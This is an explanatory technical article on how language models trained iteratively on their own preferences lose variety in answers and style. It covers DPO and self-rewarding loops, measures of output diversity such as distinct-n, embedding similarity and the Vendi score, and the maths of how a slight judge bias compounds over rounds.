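# Mode collapse and style homogenisation when language models train on their own preferences

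## What is iterated self-training, and what is a collapse of style?

Iterated self-training trains a language model in rounds, with each round's data or reward coming from the model that the previous round produced. In its best-known form, the model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and then learns to prefer the high-scoring ones. Developers like the idea because human graders are slow and expensive and may be worse than the model on hard enough questions. But nothing outside the loop fixes what a good answer looks like. If the model scores long replies with headings slightly higher than they deserve, it learns to write more of them, and the next round has fewer answers in other styles to choose from. This can happen even if benchmark scores are rising and every answer is correct.

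### Answers as a distribution

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

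When asked "What is 15% of 80?", a model spreads probability over every possible string rather than storing one answer. Many of those strings are correct answers, and asking twice can produce two different replies. Collapse, in all its senses, is a change in this probability distribution.

Pretraining on a huge body of text leaves a model with a wide spread of possible answers, because people write in so many ways. Developers then narrow that spread, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers. Next they train it on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The marking is done by a human or by a judge, which is a model that scores or compares answers. Either way, each pair carries only one bit of information, which is which answer was chosen. If the chosen answer is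 both more accurate and more neatly formatted, the pair doesn't show which of those qualities led to the choice.

### What DPO does with a pair

Training on pairs requires an assumption about how the verdicts are produced. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden reward *r* and the probability that one answer beats another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. If one reward is higher by one, that answer has a 73% chance.

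The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then looks for the model π_θ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term, the KL penalty, averages log(π_θ/π_ref) over the trained model's answers, so it grows as the trained model gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the reference model. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Rafailov and colleagues write that it also preserves diversity and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers.

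How well it does that depends on β. The best possible model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β). If the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers whose rewards differ by 0.3, the one with the higher reward ends up 1.35 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and 20 times as likely at β = 0.1.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from solving that formula for *r*. The reward of an answer turns out to be β times the log of how much training has raised its probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels in a comparison. The separate reward model drops out, and a loss on pairs remains:

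$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big)\big], \qquad g(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The chosen answer is y_w and the rejected one is y_l. The quantity g measures how far training has moved an answer from its old probability, and is positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. Subtracting the rejected answer's g from the chosen one's, multiplying by β and applying σ gives the probability that the model implicitly assigns to the recorded verdict. The loss is the negative log of this probability, so it is high when the probability is low. At the start of training, g is 0 for both answers, so the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer's g rises relative to the rejected one's. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly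 get the most weight in the update, and a version without that weighting can make the model degenerate.

A small β allows large changes in the model's probabilities. At β = 0.1, the odds between the two answers have to shift by a factor of about 3.5 billion before σ reaches 90%, which is a factor of about 1.08 per token over a 300-token answer. The loss doesn't include the many other good answers to the same prompt, so any change in their probability is a side effect.

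### One round of self-rewarding training

In ordinary DPO the verdicts come from outside. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model supply them, and their procedure is the historical model of the loop. They started from Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on two seed sets. One held 3,200 human-written prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a public data set of conversations. The other held 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. A model had written those judgements, and the researchers kept only the ones that ranked answers in the same order as human raters had. Call the result M1. A round then goes like this:

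1. A separate chat model writes new prompts, with seed prompts as examples.
2. M1 writes four answers to each prompt.
3. M1 scores every answer out of five, three times over, and the average counts.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. A tie between them drops the pair.
5. DPO on these pairs, with β = 0.1, turns M1 into M2.

The first round used 3,964 pairs. M2 then replaced M1 and produced 6,942 pairs for training M3, the last model in the experiment. Each round starts from the previous round's model. If that model also serves as the reference, the KL penalty limits how far the model can move in one round, but not how far it can move over many rounds.

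The scoring prompt adds up points to give a score out of five. An answer gets one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering the basics in a useful way. The fourth point requires the answer to be well organised and "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", and the fifth requires expert knowledge and an engaging manner. A correct, useful answer that reads like a good blog post can therefore get only three points. Some of the style preference was already in these instructions before the model trained on its own output.

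The wording of that prompt greatly affected the judging. A model fine-tuned only on the 3,200 seed answers agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when given the additive prompt, but on 26.6% when given a multiple-choice description of the same five-point scale.

The model does less of this itself than the name suggests. Humans wrote the seed answers and supplied the rankings behind the judging examples. The new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat 70B, which stayed fixed throughout. M1, M2 and M3 could each write usable prompts too, but the researchers checked this on only 30 cases. They decided when to stop each DPO run by having Anthropic's Claude 2 compare successive checkpoints. The model itself wrote the answers to the new prompts and judged them, and these two steps matter most for a collapse of style.

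The training worked by the usual measures. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% for M1 to 20.4% for M3. The model's judgments also agreed with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. Average answer length more than doubled over the same rounds, and Yuan and colleagues noted that this may have contributed to the gains.

Two of their side experiments help show what drives the loop. In one, they skipped DPO and fine-tuned on 11,254 answers that had received a perfect score. The model did no better than the baseline, with 29% wins against 30%, so the contrast with a rejected answer seems to matter. In the other, they left out the judging examples. The scores then bunched at four, and ties eliminated most of the pairs, leaving only 541 for the first round. This kind of loop therefore depends on the judge's ability to tell the model's own answers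 apart.

### Other sources for the verdict

Self-judged preferences suit open-ended requests, which have no answer key. For questions with a short final answer, researchers often replace the judge with a vote. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 answers to a question and takes the most common final result as the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Training with these rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems without an answer key.

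*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote can go wrong when it is used to order preference pairs. The model's most probable answer may lose the vote by chance, which more sampling fixes. Or the most probable answer may itself be wrong, in which case more sampling makes the vote more likely to pick it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how this wrong answer is then rewarded and gains a larger share of the vote each round. The vote ignores layout and tone, so a style can spread only if it tends to appear with the popular answer.

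In self-play, the model also writes the questions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model both as a proposer, which writes small programming puzzles, and as a solver, which answers them. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the result, so the model does not judge its own work. The proposer gets no reward for a puzzle that the solver always or never gets right. Otherwise, its reward is one minus the solver's success rate, which favours puzzles that are hard but solvable.

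These designs can be combined. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Zero, which has the model write its own questions and decides the answers by majority vote. R-Zero also penalises repeated questions. Yu and colleagues report that self-written questions tend to drift towards familiar ones, so self-play can lose variety in its questions as well as its answers.

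*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to tasks with no checkable answer, where a judge has to decide which answer is better. It updates the judge along with the other roles, but does not train it on its own scores, because pairs labelled that way risk reinforcing its biases. Instead, it uses pairs ordered by how the answers were produced. For example, an answer that the solver assembled from subtasks ranks above one that it wrote in a single attempt. This ordering is a reasonable assumption on average, but nobody checks it for each pair.

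### AI verdicts in current training

Open post-training commonly uses preference pairs judged by AI. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, sorts the main public data sets by who judges the pairs. UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 preference mixture use AI judges of roughly GPT-4's class, while HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use human raters. Training on UltraFeedback is only partly self-training, because the verdicts come from another model, but the trained model still inherits that judge's preferences.

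DPO remains a standard stage of post-training. Olmo 3, an open family of models with public checkpoints, goes through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in both its Think and Instruct lines. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked output diversity through those stages and found that the same methods had different effects depending on the training data. Published closed-loop experiments tend to use smaller models. Chu and colleagues, for instance, ran their main experiments on Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters.

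### Three kinds of collapse

Suppose a model answers "What is 15% of 80?" in four ways, all correct, with the probabilities in the second column. The remaining columns show three ways training could change these probabilities. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | At the start | Mode collapse | Style homogenisation | Model collapse, early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One line: 0.15 × 80 = 12 | 40% | 1% | 40%, now as headed steps | 42% |
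| Chatty: a tenth is 8, half of that is 4, so 12 | 30% | 1% | 30%, now as headed steps | 32% |
| Headed steps: 15/100 is 3/20, and 3/20 of 80 is 12 | 25% | 97% | 25%, as before | 26% |
| A trick: it equals 80% of 15, which is 12 | 5% | 1% | 5%, now as headed steps | 0% |

Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the acceptable answers it could once produce. In the table, nearly all the outputs are now the headed answer. Accuracy has not changed, because all four answers were correct.

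Style homogenisation occurs when a model's answers converge on the same length, layout, tone or line of reasoning. In the table, the model still does the sum in four ways, but it presents each one as steps with headings. Homogenisation often accompanies mode collapse, though either can occur alone. For example, a model that always answered this one question with just the number would have collapsed, even if its other answers had not changed. Homogenisation is easiest to see by comparing answers to different prompts, such as when answers about percentages, grief and pasta all have the same layout.

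Model collapse is the loss of the rare parts of a distribution when models train repeatedly on model output that no judge has selected. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish an early stage, in which the model loses the tails, from a late stage, in which it bears little resemblance to the original distribution, often with much less variance. If the model writes twenty answers, there is a 36% chance that none contains the trick, in which case a successor trained only on those answers has no example of it.

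In the simplest case that Shumailov and colleagues analyse, one answer eventually takes over, and each answer's chance of doing so equals its starting share. The one-liner would have a 40% chance and the trick 5%. A self-judging loop is different because the verdicts shift the shares towards whatever the judge scores highest.

The end states also differ. In *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own unselected text. By the hundredth update it was repeating a sentence about a "right time", and soon afterwards it produced only repeated tokens. Anyone reading that output would notice the failure, whereas a model with a collapsed style still writes well. *Evaluation Blindness*, a 2026 paper on silent measurement failures, points out that a metric that scores one output at a time cannot detect mode collapse in reinforcement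 learning, because each output is good on the measured dimension.

Answers can also converge between models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each open-ended prompt from each of 25 models, and found that the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline. They argue that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question, although some remains under a stricter baseline.

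Researchers do not use these names consistently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, one of which is sometimes called "mode collapse". *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) applies "mode collapse" to nonsense and endlessly repeated strings, and cites the model-collapse paper for it. *PRISM* (2026) uses the term for outputs that concentrate on a small set of familiar meanings, which is closer to the sense in the table.

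*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) counts outputs as collapsed only if they are more alike than those of some target distribution, a condition the other definitions leave implicit. It also finds that some models vary too much. A 97% share for one answer is therefore not in itself a fault. It may be fine when the prompt is a percentage calculation, but it probably isn't when the prompt asks for a poem.

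## How is variety measured, and when is losing it harmful?

To tell whether a model's answers have narrowed too far, researchers need to measure how much the answers vary and decide whether the lost variety was worth keeping. Most published scores for language models help with neither, because they are calculated from answers graded one at a time.

### Why scores for single answers miss a collapse

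Average quality scores do not measure variety. If a judge scores each of sixteen different answers to a prompt nine out of ten, replacing them all with copies of any one leaves the average at nine. If one answer had scored ten, replacing the others with copies of it would have raised the average. Accuracy has the same limitation, as do win rates, which average over comparisons between one answer from each model. Length-controlled win rates correct for answer length but do not measure variety either.

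*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared sixteen stories per prompt from each Olmo 3 model. An AI judge preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories among the sixteen, a measure explained below, fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, makes the same argument about systems in daily use and illustrates it with a simulated system whose outputs fall into 20 categories, then 8, then 3, while accuracy stays between 0.86 and 0.88. Pandey fixed the accuracy in advance, so the simulation isn't evidence for the argument. It does show that a variety measure can miss a collapse. Pandey's entropy score is relative to the maximum possible for the categories still in use. Eight evenly used categories therefore scored 0.973 in week four,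 slightly higher than the 0.965 that twenty categories scored in week one.

### Counting different words

The simplest measure of variety is distinct-n, which pools the answers and divides the number of different n-grams (runs of *n* words or tokens) by the total number. Long texts score lower than short ones, even if their choice of words is equally varied, because every extra n-gram increases the total but only new ones increase the number of different n-grams. If a self-training loop lengthened answers, distinct-n would therefore fall even if variety didn't, and shortening the answers would raise it again without making them more varied.

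Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replace the total with the number of different words one would expect in a text of that length:

$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Here N is the number of different tokens, C is the total number of tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different tokens in C random draws if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 30,522, a thousand draws give about 984 different tokens and a hundred thousand give about 29,400. The raw score falls from 0.98 to 0.29 although the tokens come from the same source, while the adjusted score is 1 both times.

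Liu and colleagues tested this on ten dialogue systems. Two systems tied on the raw score, but the adjusted score and human raters both favoured the one that wrote longer replies. Across all ten, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on one data set, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on the other. The correction is approximate because it treats all words as equally likely, which is far from true of real text. On Twitter data, the adjusted score still fell as texts got longer.

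Neither version can detect paraphrase, so sixteen retellings of one plot can score high if they use many different words. But a model that repeats itself within each story scores low even if it has written sixteen different stories.

### Comparing meanings

To get at meaning, researchers use a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity. The usual score for K answers is one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

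$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Identical answers score 0 and unrelated ones score close to 1. On the Olmo 3 stories, this score fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for the finished Think model, which means the stories became more alike. Their vocabulary still became more varied, with the length-adjusted word score rising from 0.23 to 0.80.

Embedding similarity is hard to interpret without a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, against about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the threshold that *Artificial Hivemind* treats as convergence. These values are for one encoder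 and would have to be measured again for another.

Embeddings also capture very little about style. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to different prompts, two answers from the same model had a similarity of 0.111 and two from different models had 0.109, so sharing a model's style barely affected the score.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) supports this with human ratings. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and, separately, of form. Embedding similarity correlated with the meaning ratings at 0.42, but its correlation with the form ratings (0.14) was not statistically significant. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same encoder raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61. The best predictor of the form ratings was whether both answers used lists, with a correlation of 0.59.

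If training on its own preferences led a model to turn every answer into a list with headings, an embedding-based measure of variety might barely change. Researchers therefore have to measure length, lists, headings and stock openings directly to detect style homogenisation.

### The Vendi score

Average distance has another problem, which is that it flattens out as variety grows. If a large sample splits evenly into two unrelated groups of identical answers, the average distance is 0.5. With four groups it is 0.75 and with eight it is 0.875. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that gives 2, 4 and 8 for these cases. It takes a table of similarities between all *n* answers, divides every entry by *n*, and computes the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to one. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

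$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

When answers fall into groups, identical within each group and unrelated across groups, each non-zero eigenvalue is one group's share of the answers. If sixteen answers are split evenly between two unrelated styles, the eigenvalues are ½ and ½, the entropy is log 2, and the score is 2. With a fifteen-to-one split, the eigenvalues are 15/16 and 1/16, and the score is about 1.26. The score for sixteen answers ranges from 1, when all are identical, to 16, when all are unrelated.

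The user chooses the similarity function for the Vendi score, so the same sixteen answers can score high for style and low for meaning. Studies usually use the cosine similarity between embeddings, which has the baseline problem again. If all sixteen answers express different ideas but every pair has a similarity of 0.7, the Vendi score is 3.9 rather than 16. The fall from 6.9 to 2.6 on the Olmo 3 stories is good evidence of narrowing, but the scores don't show how many different plots there were.

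An effective number also hides the shape of the distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the comparison in 617 metaphors about time and found that 85% used a river, while the rest were spread over many less common comparisons. The effective number of comparisons was 1.86, but two groups of similar size would give about the same number. Reporting the largest group's share alongside the effective number removes the ambiguity.

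*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers a family of scores that give different weight to rare items. The 15 to 1 split scores 1.48 at order 0.5, which is sensitive to the single odd answer, and 1.07 at infinite order, which depends only on the largest share. The paper recommends a low order for diversity, the infinite order for duplicates, and a separate measure of quality. The separate measure is needed because sixteen unrelated pieces of nonsense would get a perfect 16.

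### Contradictions, pass@k and policy entropy

Two answers can be about the same thing and still disagree. To detect this, researchers use a classifier that estimates the probabilities that one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They subtract the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, average over all pairs in both directions, and subtract the result from one. A score of 0 means the answers all imply one another, 1 means they are logically neutral, and a score above 1 means contradiction outweighs entailment.

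These classifiers are trained on single sentences, so the Olmo 3 study compares the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of another, and so on. Two answers that make the same points in a different order can then look unrelated. A high score could also mean either that the model's answers express several legitimate positions or just that they are inconsistent.

Where a program can check the answers, pass@k gives the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@16 are both 50%, so extra attempts don't help. If another model solves every problem 30% of the time, its pass@1 is only 30%, but its pass@16 is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or about 99.7%. Pass@k ignores the method used, so sixteen correct answers by one method count the same as sixteen by different methods, and a lucky guess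 counts as a success.

Policy entropy comes from reinforcement learning, where "policy" means the model under training. It measures how evenly the model spreads its probability:

$$H(x) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

For the four invented answers to "What is 15% of 80?", the starting shares of 40, 30, 25 and 5% have an entropy of 1.22, or an effective number of 3.4 answers. After mode collapse, with shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1%, the effective number is 1.2. In the style homogenisation column it stays at 3.4 because the shares haven't changed, even though every answer now has the same layout.

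Nobody can sum over every possible string, and Friedman and Dieng give this kind of difficulty as a reason to measure samples instead. Training software usually tracks the average entropy of the next token. This takes little compute and gives an early warning of lost variety, but it doesn't distinguish a choice between two synonyms from a choice between two lines of argument.

### When meaning and form move in opposite directions

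Answers can lose variety in meaning and in form separately, because a judge can reward the same facts in any layout or the same layout with any facts. Qiu and colleagues tracked the two separately, using 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. They sampled at least 30 answers to each of 279 open-ended prompts from 18 models. For each measure, they compared the distance between answers from the same model with the distance between answers from different models.

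Different models' answers were similar in content but recognisably different in style. Measured by embeddings, an answer was almost as close to another model's answer as to a second answer from the same model. But when compared on stock opening and closing lines, answers from different models were nearly as far apart as random pairs of answers.

Fifteen of the models came from five open families with a release in each year from 2024 to 2026, which allowed a comparison over time. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The overall topic converged while much of the detail and wording diverged:

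| Property compared | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Whole-answer embedding | −10.0% |
| Sentence-by-sentence content | +9.6% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Answer length | +31.5% |
| Richness of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock closing lines | +169.0% |

Preference training can also make models more alike by one measure and less alike by another. Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3, another open model, at matching stages of training. The embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO, but by the end of training the models differed more in their use of headings and stock openings.

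The within-model figures matter most for a self-training loop, because the loop trains a model on its own answers. The yearly trend doesn't show that such loops caused the narrowing, since model size and architecture also changed between releases.

### Separating lost errors from lost answers

Losing variety is an improvement when the lost answers were wrong. If a model gets a sum wrong in eight different ways, training that removes those errors will make its answers less varied. The Olmo 3 study therefore measures variety twice, once among all sixteen answers and once among the correct ones only. If only the first measure falls, training has removed errors. If the second falls too, the model has lost correct answers that it used to give.

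In an invented example, a model gives sixteen answers before training. Eight are wrong and unrelated to each other, and eight are correct, split evenly between two unrelated methods. After training, all sixteen of its answers are correct.

| | Vendi score, all answers | Vendi score, correct answers only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 8 | 2 |
| After, both methods still equally common | 2 | 2 |
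| After, only one method left | 1 | 1 |

The first column falls steeply in both outcomes, but only the second outcome loses useful variety. On the real models, the share of lost variety that came from genuine narrowing differed widely by task. It was under 10% on one coding benchmark and 83% on instruction following.

The test can only use problems for which the model gives at least two correct answers. Hard problems therefore drop out for a weak model and come back once it improves, so the averages before and after cover different problems. The test also needs a way to decide which answers are correct, which for essays or advice would probably be a judge's quality score. If the judge marks down plain prose, the test would count the disappearance of plain prose as the removal of bad answers and miss the bias it is supposed to expose.

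### Where the remaining loss matters

For many uses, less variety is an improvement. Software that reads a model's output, for example, needs the same format every time. Access-control decisions should also be consistent, but Pandey describes a service that gave different decisions on the same request depending on whether it arrived through the web page or the programming interface.

Repeated sampling helps only if the attempts differ. On a set of school mathematics problems, taking a majority vote over sixteen answers raised the Olmo 3 base model's score by 24 points and the finished Think model's by 0.4 points. This comparison exaggerates the effect of lost variety, because Think already scored 93% and had little room to improve.

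A fairer comparison uses two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems in one attempt. One was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The other was Think with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, which is not how it normally runs. The directly trained model had twice the variety among its correct answers. It gained 15 points from voting, against 7 for Think, and its pass@16 was 79%, against 68%. Self-rewarding training also depends on repeated sampling, since a judge can't usefully rank four nearly identical answers.

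In creative work, the harm is spread across users. Each person who asks for a metaphor about time may be happy with a river, and only someone who collects many answers will notice that 80% of them mention a river. It is unknown whether human writing is more varied. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small attempt to collect human metaphors because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

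Contested questions are the hardest case, because none of these measures can show which views have disappeared. A model could argue one side of a dispute in sixteen very different ways and score well on both word-based and embedding-based measures. It could also cover all the main positions while using the same template for every answer. Detecting missing views requires listing the positions and counting how often each one appears.

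## Why does repeated self-selection favour one kind of answer?

A judge's preference for one style can be so slight that one round of training barely changes the model's answers. In a self-training loop, however, each round applies that preference again to a mix of answers it has already shifted, so the shifts multiply. How far the mix shifts depends largely on whether the reference model stays fixed or is updated along with the model being trained.

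### How the rounds compound

Under a KL penalty, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this in a few lines. For a single prompt, the task is to find the probabilities π(y) that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

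and also add up to one. A Lagrange multiplier λ handles that condition, and setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for log π(y) gives the old log-probability, plus r(y)/β, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. So one ideal round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

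Now suppose that each round's finished model becomes the reference model for the next round, and that the judge never changes. The second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again, and after T rounds

$$\pi_T(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{T\, r(y)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_0(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta / T}\right)$$

T rounds at β therefore give the same result as one round at β/T. For example, twenty rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.005.

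If the reference model stays fixed at the initial model π_0, every round has the same optimum, π_0·exp(r/β). The first round reaches it, so later rounds add nothing.

When the judge's scores vary between rounds, the total exponent is the sum of the rewards from all rounds, divided by β. Random errors tend to cancel in that sum, but a lasting bias accumulates.

Suppose two equally correct styles, one long and one short, each start with half of the answers, and the judge gives long answers 0.02 more reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge picks the long answer 50.5% of the time, and a researcher would need about 40,000 comparisons to tell that from a coin toss. At β = 0.1, this gap adds 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 per round to the log-odds of the long style (the log of the ratio of long to short answers).

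| Rounds | Equivalent single-round β | Long style's share, reference reset | Long style's share, reference fixed | Share if it had started at 5%, reference reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 55% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.033 | 65% | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 88% | 55% | 28% |
| 20 | 0.005 | 98% | 55% | 74% |

The last column shows that a style can start out uncommon and still take over if it has a steady advantage and enough rounds. With a stronger preference, this takes very few rounds. If the judge picked the long answer 60% of the time, the reward gap would be 0.41, and one ideal round at β = 0.1 would take the long style from 50% to 98%.

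### Why developers reset the reference anyway

*TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes resetting as typical of iterative DPO and warns that if noisy verdicts distort one round's model, the distortion becomes part of the next round's objective. The compounding also occurs in methods other than DPO. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) puts several iterative methods into one framework with a closed-form update of this kind, and the methods differ only in their loss functions.

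Developers accept the risk because updating the reference model lets the trained model improve more. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) ran iterative DPO on mathematics problems. The model trained with an updated reference beat the one trained with a fixed reference by a large margin, but its solutions also quickly became less varied.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that each round of iterative DPO with a moving reference brings the model closer to the optimal one. The distance to the optimum, measured by KL divergence, shrinks by at least the KL divergence between the new model and the old. The proof holds for any fixed reward, so this progress is desirable if the reward is the one people care about, but with a biased judge the model moves steadily towards whatever the judge scores highest.

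Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to show a trait such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone. Then they ran repeated cycles of DPO in which the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When each cycle continued from the latest model and used it as the reference, the optimism score held steady or rose under most settings, and some runs ended at an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits grew under only one combination of settings, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

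That is roughly what the formula predicts, but restarting resets the weights as well as the reference model, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also used no judge, and instead the newer model's answer always won, a more consistent preference than a real judge would have.

The same experiment suggests that a model can become more mystical without mode collapse, because it can still express the trait in many ways. Roe and colleagues also measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible continuations. This measure initially rose along with the trait, but fell in the runs where the text broke down.

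### Training only on the winners

The compounding doesn't depend on a KL penalty or on rejected answers. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a simpler loop, modelled on image generators that offer four pictures and let the user keep one. The model draws K outputs, and a judge picks one of them with probability

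$$P(y_k \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}}$$

For K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next model learns to imitate the winners, and the cycle repeats.

Each round multiplies an output's probability by K times its chance of beating K − 1 random competitors, so by at most K. As K grows, this factor approaches exp(r) divided by its average over all outputs. That is the KL formula with β = 1, so T rounds of picking winners from large sets are equivalent to one round of reinforcement learning from human feedback at β = 1/T. With smaller sets, the log-odds for a slight preference change at about (K − 1)/K of the limiting rate, which is half for pairs and three-quarters for sets of four.

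Ferbach and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the improvement per round:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\big[e^{r}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[e^{r}\big] + \frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here r_* is the highest reward that any of the starting model's outputs can get. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance of the exponentiated reward, which measures how much the judge's scores differ across the model's outputs. If all outputs score the same, selection cannot raise the reward.

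Suppose the long and short styles have rewards of 0.2 and 0 and equal shares, and the judge compares pairs. The bound then guarantees a gain of 0.0050, and the actual gain is 0.0055. By the time the long style has 98% of the answers, the variance is about a fourteenth of what it was, and the gain is correspondingly small. In the limit, the average reward reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero. The loop raises the average score by reducing the differences in score that make further gains possible, so a flattening reward curve can mean that the remaining answers score nearly the same.

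The final result is that if the starting model gives some probability to outputs with the top reward, the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to those outputs. All other outputs disappear, and the ones that remain keep their original proportions. The four invented answers to "What is 15% of 80?" start with shares of 40, 30, 25 and 5%. If the judge scores the headed steps (25%) and the trick (5%) equally and above the other two, the loop ends with 83% headed steps and 17% trick. If it scores all four equally, their shares don't change.

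Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a data set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, the judge kept 2,500 winners, and the model trained on those. When the reward was an image classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds.

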